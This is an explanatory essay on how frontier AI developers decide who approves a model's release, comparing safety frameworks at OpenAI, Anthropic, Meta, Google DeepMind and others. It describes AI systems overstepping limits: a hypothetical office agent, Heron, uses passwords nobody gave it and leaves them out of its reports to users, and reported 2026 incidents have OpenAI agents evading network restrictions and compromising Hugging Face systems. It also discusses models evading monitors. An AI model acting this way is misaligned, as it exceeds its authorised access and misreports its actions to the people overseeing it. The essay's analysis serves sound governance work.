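# Who signs off on the alignment of a frontier AI model before release

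## What a release gate is and what it certifies

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test a new model before customers may use it, and someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body declares that it does. The recorded declaration is the sign-off. Whoever signs takes responsibility for the claim that the model met the conditions, which is narrower than the claim that the model is harmless.

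Some conditions concern what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Others, called alignment requirements, concern how it tends to behave, such as whether it reports its own actions honestly and stays inside the task that someone authorised. A company may give any safety requirement a safety owner, a person or team answerable for it and separate from the people answerable for shipping the model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for one such role, a dedicated executive risk officer, in twelve companies' published policies and found that only Anthropic set out a comparable position in detail.

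### How developers came to publish their rules

Developers write the rules for their own gates, in documents that most of them call safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed within months with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The British government asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. To help readers compare these policies, it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible practices that already uses much of the vocabulary of thresholds, mitigations and residual risk.

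At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The promise had some effect. A dated list compiled at the Oxford Internet Institute for *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows that Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic published between May and July 2024, and that seven companies followed in February 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. That brought the total to twelve developers, and it was still twelve in September 2026. The growth since then has been in revisions to existing frameworks. Anthropic's policy, for example, has gone through nine labelled versions.

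Several strong developers are missing from the list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and urged the French company Mistral to publish one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that Chinese companies have signed a joint Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment under an industry alliance. A joint pledge, however, is different from a company's own procedure for deciding on a release.

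### From test results to a published decision

A release gate is the procedure for deciding "whether, how, and under what conditions" a developer makes a system available, in the words of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Test teams first gather evidence by trying to draw out the most dangerous things a model can do, attacking its safeguards, and watching how it acts in staged tasks. Some teams assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

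Someone must then decide whether the evidence shows that the model has crossed a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply safeguards such as monitoring, limits on access, or training the model to refuse harmful requests. The UK government advised companies to tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too immature for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, so even this early step requires some judgement.

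After the developer applies safeguards, its staff assess the remaining danger, called the residual risk. Someone uses that assessment to recommend for or against release, and someone decides whether to approve it. Approval includes accepting the residual risk, which requires a judgment that testing can't provide. A test team can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but the approver must decide how many failures the public should have to bear.

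Under Microsoft's framework, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), staff document what the model can do before and after mitigation and send the file, with a recommendation, to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance. They must argue that mitigation has brought the risk down to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that customers can deploy it securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Because benefits are part of the case, an approval at Microsoft certifies a trade-off, not just a level of danger. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and Microsoft publishes the model's risk classification. Other developers put much of this material in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards published with the model.

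Companies differ in who approves a release. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to its chief scientist. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee decides. Amazon leaves the decision to its senior leadership. Outsiders often cannot tell who decides. Stelling and colleagues criticize the frameworks for leaving it unclear who holds final decision or veto rights, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

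### Four powers, one invented release

A safety team can advise on a release, approve it, veto it, or review it afterwards. Company documents sometimes blur these roles by using words like "oversight", and the easiest way to distinguish them is to apply each to the same case.

Suppose a company plans to release an office agent called Heron. Its written alignment requirement allows at most one violation in 500 staged tasks, where a violation means using a password that nobody gave Heron. The safety team counts six violations, and in four of them Heron also left the password out of its report to the user. The product team replies that the staged tasks are artificial and that monitoring will catch any real case.

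If the safety team can only advise, it writes to the chief executive and recommends a delay. The chief executive reads the memo, sides with the product team and releases Heron on Thursday with extra monitoring. This breaks no rules, and the chief executive has accepted the residual risk. If the company keeps such memos, there is a record of the warning.

If the same safety team has the power to approve, Heron cannot ship without its signature, so the agent is not released on Thursday. The product team must retrain the agent or bring better evidence, and the delay costs the company money until the safety team is satisfied. The release would also be delayed if the safety team were merely short of staff and had not finished reading the results.

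Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, whereas a launch that needs approval waits until the team gives it. The team found six violations in Heron, so it could have stopped the release under either rule. But if the test results had arrived on Friday, Heron would have shipped on Thursday under a veto. This difference matters a great deal when testing time is short.

Finally, suppose the team may review only after release. Heron ships, and eight weeks later the team reports that the company ignored its own condition. The report may improve the next release and may even lead the company to withdraw this one, but customers will already have had the agent for those eight weeks. If the company had let people download the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, it could not withdraw the downloaded copies.

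Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that only the power to stop counts as control. Their model is the poll before a rocket launch, in which the launch director asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This is a useful corrective to companies that list advisory bodies as if they could stop a release. But it is a little too strict by the paper's own standards, which treat the number of decisions changed after a challenge as a better sign of control than the number of stops, because an adviser can change decisions too. A formal veto can also overstate a team's power, since it is of little use if the chief executive can dismiss the team. One body can also hold different powers over different matters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, approves the company's threat models but only makes recommendations on releases.

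### Can it do harm, or will it?

Heron could face two different gates. A capability gate tests whether the agent could break into a corporate network if a criminal told it to, and an alignment gate tests whether it breaks in when nobody told it to. The UK government made this distinction in 2023, when it listed dangerous capabilities separately from "controllability issues", meaning a model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want.

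Published frameworks deal mostly with capability. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern and adds that several developers wrote new sections in 2025, some of them on misalignment. Google DeepMind has a misalignment category, but it defines all its thresholds, including those for misalignment, as levels of capability rather than behaviour.

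xAI did write down a number for behaviour. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This is an odd pass mark, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have cleared it. It did not last, either. By the end of June 2026, as Zhu records, xAI had replaced the figure with a general statement about acceptable risk, and Zhu could find no published account of the change.

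Developers built their frameworks around capability partly because of the threat they had in mind. If the worry is a terrorist using a chatbot, the terrorist supplies the intention, and the developer need only ask how much help the model gives. The frameworks also have an "if-then" design, which Stelling and colleagues describe as a pairing of indicators: when a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a matching one. Capability suits this design because a company can anticipate an ability and prepare the safeguard.

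Stelling and colleagues list three arguments on which safety cases typically rely: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. A developer that can make either of the first two arguments may leave the model's inclinations an open question. The safety case depends on alignment only when the model can do serious damage and get around the safeguards. The same study found that most developers respond to the risk of losing control of a model with a list of open research directions, so the frameworks offer little guidance on what to do if a model fails at that point.

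The two gates therefore certify different things. A pass at a capability gate means either that testers tried as hard as they could to elicit the harmful result and failed, or that they succeeded and judged the safeguards sufficient. The pass can be wrong if they tested poorly. A pass at an alignment gate is a forecast, based on a sample of test situations, of how the model will act outside them. An alignment gate also needs a maximum acceptable rate of violations. Someone at Heron's developer had to choose one violation in 500 rather than none or five, because the test results could not determine the limit.

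### What makes a gate hard

A hard gate is a requirement that stops the release if the model fails it, rather than an aim the developer only reports on. It needs a condition written down before the results come in, a test that a model can fail, a named decision-maker, and a consequence that follows without a new decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a comparison with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic.

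Most frameworks contain only some of these parts. Cohere names its chief scientist as the decider, but METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting a deployment in its framework, so the chief scientist has no published standard to apply. xAI had numerical pass marks, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find no procedure that connected a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment. Every company that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

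Meta's framework shows why the consequence of reaching a threshold matters. In the first version, the heading for a model that reached the high-risk threshold was "Do not release". The April 2026 version replaced it with "Deploy with mitigations", a change that Zhu classes as a weakening and that Meta announced in its change log. Both versions call for mitigations that reduce the risk to a moderate level, so they differ less than the headings suggest, but the default is different. The first version withheld a model above the threshold unless something changed, while the new one allows release if someone judges the mitigations sufficient, which is the kind of fresh decision a hard gate is supposed to avoid.

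Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules don't remove judgement but only move it into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. At Heron's developer, the argument would shift to whether a password in an open file counts as one that "nobody gave" the agent. It is still better to argue about a written condition before the launch date is fixed than about a memo on the Wednesday night.

### Before training, before internal use, before release

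A gate can come at three points: before the developer trains a model further, before its own staff and systems begin to use the model (internal deployment), and before outsiders get access. The UK government divided the later stages more finely. It also treated giving a model tools or internet access as a reason for new safeguards, along with releasing its weights, which is irreversible. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

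External release is the natural point to check for misuse, because that is when criminals can get access to the model. The main exception is theft, which is why developers also set security conditions during training. A misaligned agent, however, can overstep its task before release, on the developer's own network, where staff may already have given it code, credentials and computing power. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of misalignment from agents working inside the companies, and reported the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

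Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, report that between May and July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A gate at external release could not have prevented this, because the agents did the damage during training and testing. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and California's law on frontier AI already mentions extensive internal use alongside deployment. A company that takes alignment seriously as a condition of release will need someone with the power to refuse approval well before the release.

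## The view that executives should decide on safety advice

In the version of the story where Heron treated safety as advice, nobody broke a rule when the chief executive read the safety team's memo and released the agent anyway. There is a respectable case for that rule, and OpenAI has built its published release procedure on it, though many people will think the rule itself was the mistake.

### Why leave it to the chief executive?

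Suppose instead that Heron needed the safety team's signature, that the team signed, and that the agent then leaked a client's files. The chief executive would point to the signature, the safety team would reply that it had tested only the tasks it knew about, and the product team would note that its agent had passed. If the safety team only advises, it is much easier to establish who was responsible, because the chief executive accepted the residual risk after being warned and cannot shift the blame to anyone else.

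Executives also see more of what is at stake. A safety team can report that Heron broke its rule six times, but it is badly placed to judge the harm a month's delay would do, what rival agents already do, or how much customers would gain. Some of these considerations also bear on safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, once wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If they are right, holding a model back also does some harm to safety, which a team that only counts violations will never report. Safeguards also take computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Deciding whether the monitoring is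 worth that overhead involves much more than the safety team's budget.

A single decision-maker is also quick, both to release a model and to stop work when something goes wrong. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the work. Requiring a committee vote could have made that delay longer.

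The need for speed is a good reason to let one person stop a model alone, but a weaker reason to let one person release it. Waiting a week to release a model rarely makes anyone less safe, except perhaps when defenders need it against an attack already under way. A company could easily stop models quickly and still take longer to approve releases.

The executive who sees all the benefits of a release also receives a good share of them, in revenue and reputation, while much of the residual risk falls on people outside the company. The person accountable for the decision inside the company is also not necessarily held accountable outside it. When California's attorney general sued over the events of July 2026, he named the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to a hundred unidentified defendants, but no executive.

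The view therefore depends on good advice reaching the executive before the decision, and on someone above the executive being able to correct a bad decision. OpenAI's procedure provides for both.

### From a test score to a recommendation

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the first version of its framework, in 2023, to prepare its leadership and board for safety decisions. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

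Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent.

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written safeguard standards for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had. OpenAI announced the first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, in *Path to Astra* in September 2026.

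Before a deployment, staff run automated tests on the model. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, on its strongest settings, because a determined attacker would look for ways past the refusals. They still treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The scores go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

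The SAG makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, which considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores. It may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers how severe harm could happen, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any important gaps in the information. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which is a sensible instruction for an adviser but an odd one for a body that outsiders may expect to hold back releases.

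One clause shows why OpenAI thinks executives should make the final judgement. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Tests of OpenAI's own model could not establish what a competitor has done or how the overall risk would change. The clause also means that a model could fail and later pass without being changed.

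### How Heron would fare under OpenAI's rules

The procedure so far is about what a model can do. If Heron came before the SAG with its six violations but fell below High in every tracked category, the violations would trigger nothing in the framework. OpenAI could still delay the release for other reasons.

If Heron reached High in cybersecurity, alignment would begin to count. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of such a system. To show that they are sufficient, staff can argue that:

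- the model cannot carry out long tasks on its own;
- it applies human values consistently in new situations, with minimal signs of deception;
- it understands and follows instructions, even vague ones;
- people and monitoring systems would detect and stop harmful actions; or
- the system around it gives it no means of doing the harm.

At least one of these arguments must address each plausible route to severe harm, but only the second and third are about alignment. Heron's record would count heavily against both, since it used passwords that nobody gave it and then left them out of its reports. But the product team could avoid relying on either. It could argue, as it did in the original dispute, that monitoring will catch any real case, or it could take away Heron's access to stored passwords. The SAG could then honestly recommend release without certifying anything about whether Heron was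 aligned.

This design is sensible because engineers can check a list of permissions much more easily than a model's values. But an executive may read "safeguards sufficient" without noticing which argument supports that conclusion. If the argument relies on monitoring, the conclusion fails once a model learns to avoid the monitors. OpenAI foresaw this problem. In its framework, it lists the tendency to undermine safeguards as a subject for research and proposes that the safeguards for a High or Critical model must hold up even if the model has that tendency.

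### Who may decide without whom

OpenAI defines each body's powers in an appendix to the framework, more clearly than most companies do. "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the residual risk. It also appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and chooses the group's chair, who makes final decisions within the SAG when needed.

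Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI adds that the group cannot "filibuster". The purpose is reasonable, since a divided or overworked committee should not be able to block a release by never finishing its work, as the short-staffed team at Heron's developer could when its signature was compulsory. But as written, the permission is not limited to cases of delay, so the chief executive could approve a release before the group had met.

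The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is above the chief executive. Under the appendix, the committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. The full board, rather than the committee, can reverse a decision or impose a different course.

California's attorney general also negotiated with OpenAI before the company changed its corporate structure in October 2025. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), mentions concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Such concessions constrain OpenAI to some extent, because it can't go back on a promise to a state as easily as it can rewrite its own framework. But that phrase alone doesn't give the committee power to halt a release.

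### A second framework for the regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework starts from a much lower level of harm: more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident.

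OpenAI also makes loss of control one of its four categories of risk. It defines this as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On paper, this ties alignment much more closely to the release decision, because OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. But the three risk tiers for loss of control mostly describe what a model can do. A model reaches the second tier, for instance, if it works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. An executive could therefore satisfy the rule without anyone having decided how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

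The more useful requirement is that OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would stop holding. The SAG's recommendations inform this record, as do outside experts' views where OpenAI thinks it appropriate to ask for them. If Heron's chief executive had written on the Wednesday that the release was acceptable only as long as monitoring caught every stolen password, the first one it missed would have reopened the decision. Such a record is a good way to keep a single decision-maker honest, provided someone else reads it.

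### The July 2026 incident and the earlier reviews

No release decision was pending when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and failed to comply with its own internal policies. It also reports OpenAI's claim that the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesman replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a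 challenge that every major AI lab has identified. But if OpenAI did learn of the problem from Hugging Face, it hardly matters how wise its chief executive is or how candid the SAG is, because nobody had any advice to give.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. The company also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It classed Astra as Critical in September under the existing framework, and no third version seems to have followed by early December.

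OpenAI has instead described its new practices in a series of posts. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they were a goal and not yet a requirement.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a fuller account. OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

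| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI tests | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Whether teams of its strongest models can break out | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their daily work | Alignment, and how easily others can monitor the model | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | More alignment and safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models | Alignment, automated filters and investigation afterwards |

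OpenAI relies less on isolation at each step, so alignment matters more. It does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it keeps the model in a closed environment. Once staff start to use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and a misaligned action could damage the systems that OpenAI runs on. Before this step, OpenAI tests, among other things, whether the model gets around security restrictions, which is very close to what Heron did. Staff also replay records of real programming work to see how the new model would behave. Under these rules, somebody would have had to look at Heron's six violations before employees or customers got the agent.

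OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained in December that staff track signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and use them when deciding whether to continue or change a run.

OpenAI is less clear about who can say no. It writes that determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG, while the SSC provides oversight. The SAG still has a role in release decisions, because the 2025 framework has it review the reports for every deployment the framework covers, including some powerful agents used only inside the company. For other decisions, "may" leaves open whether the SAG will see them, and someone has to choose which ones it sees. If that person also runs the research project, a warning could be lost before it reaches any executive.

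The SAG only advises on releases, but it can have the final say on whether OpenAI publishes an incident. Any employee can propose publication, and the SAG decides if staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI at least makes clear who can overrule its chief executive, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not establish for Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also relies on different evidence from what Heron's safety team collected. Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds are levels of ability, so a model would not cross one just by misbehaving often in tests. A very capable and well-behaved model could face more scrutiny than a weaker agent that steals passwords. This is defensible if the only concern is catastrophe, but it is of little use to a customer who wants to know whether the agent will stay within its task.

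The new default in Meta's April 2026 revision, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, also shifts the burden of proof. Previously, an executive who wanted to release a high-risk model had to explain why it need not be withheld. Now the safety staff have to explain why the mitigations are not good enough, so doubt makes release more likely. A company that gives its executives the final decision should be especially careful about the default it sets, because the default is often the safety team's only advantage.

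### When the executive overrules the advice

The obvious objection to advisory safety teams is that a chief executive can ignore them. OpenAI's defenders can answer that its chief executive does not have the final say, because the SSC can review a decision and demand reports on it, and the board can reverse it. These powers may influence decisions even when nobody uses them, since an executive who expects the SSC to ask for the SAG's recommendation has a reason to take it seriously.

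However, the 2025 framework does not require the leadership to tell the committee when a decision goes against the SAG, and the committee cannot act on what it does not know. A release also does not have to wait until the committee has read the file, so the committee's oversight, like the veto at Heron's developer, can come too late.

Oversight of this kind is also far too slow for an emergency. According to California, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and OpenAI did not know about it for days, so a board committee could have done little. OpenAI has responded with a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this helps only if someone on duty has the authority to give the instruction.

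The framework does make it harder to overrule the SAG in secret. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning, employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach of the rules. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for the decision, but not the SAG's recommendation, so the public may not learn that the company's own advisers opposed a release.

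OpenAI could close much of this gap by requiring its leadership to notify the SSC before overruling the SAG, and to wait a few days for a reply unless the delay would be dangerous. The chief executive would still make the decision and be accountable for it, but the committee would learn of the disagreement while the board could still stop the release.

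## The view that a separate safety owner must approve

On this view, Heron can't be released until someone whose job is safety approves it, even if the chief executive wants to release it. This is stricter than requiring OpenAI's leadership to warn a board committee before overruling its advisers, which would inform the board of the objection but wouldn't let the safety team stop the release. Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to this arrangement, and in September 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of it for training runs. NASA and Boeing have much longer experience with it, some of it discouraging.

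### Why someone else should sign

Alignment test results are usually open to argument. Heron's product team could point out that the staged tasks were artificial, that two of the six passwords were in a file anyone could open, and that the previous version did worse. These points may all be true, but people whose bonuses depend on Thursday's launch will find them more convincing than people who gain nothing from it. They will also tend to raise them one at a time, so that, without anyone lying, six violations are reduced to four and the company decides that four is acceptable.

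A safety owner has the opposite bias. Nobody will blame her if customers wait an extra month for an office agent, so she may treat every oddity as a reason for delay. The case for separation allows for this bias, because it requires only that the people who want the release persuade someone who doesn't share their reasons for wanting it.

Different safety questions also call for different expertise. An alignment researcher knows how to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A misuse specialist knows how criminals phrase their requests and how often a filter misses them. A security engineer knows how a thief might copy the model's weights. Few people can judge all of this, so anyone who signs for everything is relying on colleagues' judgment for most of it. Defenders of separation conclude that a company needs several owners, each signing for a subject they understand.

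Supporters also argue that requiring a signature forces the safety owner to answer, because the company can't release the model until the owner does. If something later goes wrong, an investigator can start with the signer's name, the date and the evidence the signer had at the time.

### Two owners, one agent

Suppose Heron's developer appoints one owner for alignment and another for safeguards against misuse. The product team responds to the failed test by removing Heron's access to stored passwords and adding a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud. The safeguards owner spends a week attacking the filter, fails to get past it, and signs off. The alignment owner refuses to sign off because, although Heron can no longer reach the passwords, it left something important out of its report to the user in four cases, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't also leave out a deleted file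 or a failed backup.

So the team retrains Heron to follow instructions more closely. In the next round of tests, it commits no violations and reports everything it did, so the alignment owner signs. The safeguards owner then withdraws approval, because the retrained agent also follows a fraudster's instructions more closely, and the earlier attacks tested the filter with a less compliant model. Both owners are right. A single "safety" score could have hidden the new danger by offsetting it with the gain in honesty.

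The same division appears in real risk assessments. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and separately that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. An alignment specialist could vouch for the first claim but would need a monitoring specialist's help with the second.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has one executive for all of these subjects, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, the RSO approves decisions to train or deploy a model based on assessments of its capabilities and safeguards. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure there are enough staff and money to carry it out, and settles questions of interpretation.

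In outline, staff write a Capability Report on what the model can do and, if it needs stronger protection, a Safeguards Report. Colleagues from other teams look for weaknesses in the reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide together whether the evidence is good enough and whether to deploy the model. Because the decision is joint, the chief executive cannot, at least on paper, release a model that the RSO refuses to approve.

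If the two agreed to go ahead, they first had to send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Version 2.2 did not require either body's consent, but both would receive the documents before the release and could object in time. OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee its Safety and Security Committee that chance.

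The procedure required staff to address alignment only if a model became able to do the whole job of a junior researcher at Anthropic. They would then have to write what the policy called an affirmative case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of several developers, quotes the requirement that this case identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. The RSO could sign off on a less capable agent, such as Heron, without an affirmative case.

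The same comparison quotes Google DeepMind's plan, under which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan gives three councils as examples, joined by "and/or". To learn who approved a particular response, an investigator would first have to find out which of them met, whereas at Anthropic she would already have two names.

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy to the RSO anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate against them. A report about the RSO can go to the board instead. The RSO sees mainly what other people choose to include in their reports, so an engineer who knows what they left out needs a way to disclose it. The RSO must promptly tell the board about any breach that creates a material risk of catastrophe.

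Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became its responsible scaling officer in October 2024 while he was also its chief science officer. He understands the models and is senior enough to stand up to a chief executive. But a chief science officer also has to make the next model better, so he has a stake in the launch and is not fully separate from the people building the models.

The RSO and the chief executive also propose changes to the rules under which they sign, although the board must approve the changes after consulting the Trust. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its "ASL-3" level of protection so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, but an officer who can help change a standard shortly before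 certifying a model against it is a weaker check than one who cannot.

### What survived version 3

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to pause. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, attributed the change partly to the speed of AI development. Version 3.0 kept the principle that particular people must approve the most important steps. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments that matter most include the "veto points" for the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Trust on big advances in capability.

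If that reading is correct, more people can now say no, since version 2.2 required Anthropic only to tell the board and the Trust, but their refusals may be harder to defend. Under a fixed condition, an officer can show that the model failed to meet it. Under a flexible policy, the officer has to win the argument on judgement alone, perhaps against colleagues who have already promised customers a date. thezvi describes version 3.0 as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so that everything ultimately depends on trust in the company. A veto still has value under such a policy, but much of that value depends on who holds it.

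The August *Risk Report* records further changes to Anthropic's governance and review procedures. It describes a review before internal deployment, which is a sensible point to ask for a sign-off on alignment. Anthropic also had its own Claude models review the risk assessment. They may catch errors that people miss, but a review by the company's own product is not independent of the company's interests.

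### OpenAI's three approvers

OpenAI's post of 28 September 2026 on safety cases for training is much closer to the separate-owner view than its Preparedness Framework is. The Chinese financial journalist 卜 describes the approval procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that wants to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run writes the safety case. Another member of staff then writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in that case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. The file then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

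The written dissent may be the best part of this design. Everybody at Heron's developer might have accepted that monitoring would catch a stolen password until a colleague assigned to disagree asked how the monitors would notice one that Heron left out of its report. An objection is also easier to write when it is assigned, because an engineer who volunteers the same one on the Wednesday night risks being blamed for ruining the launch.

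OpenAI also wants to change the incentives of the people who ship models. The leader of a training run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that performance reviews would take both into account. This could weaken the bias that makes a separate safety owner necessary, although a successful model will probably always help a researcher's career more than a well-argued safety case.

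Approval would not be permanent. If staff discovered a problem that undermined the safety case, such as a new security hole, they would have to start a plan for pausing every affected run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, without a decision from any approver.

thezvi would go further and give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that they don't all sit at one level of management. The worry is reasonable, since two of the three approvers run research. Their presence does not weaken the head of safety's veto, because one refusal is enough. What could weaken it is the reporting line. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, OpenAI's safety teams now report to a vice president of research and safety. If that vice president also signs for research,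 the head of safety may have to veto her own manager's training run.

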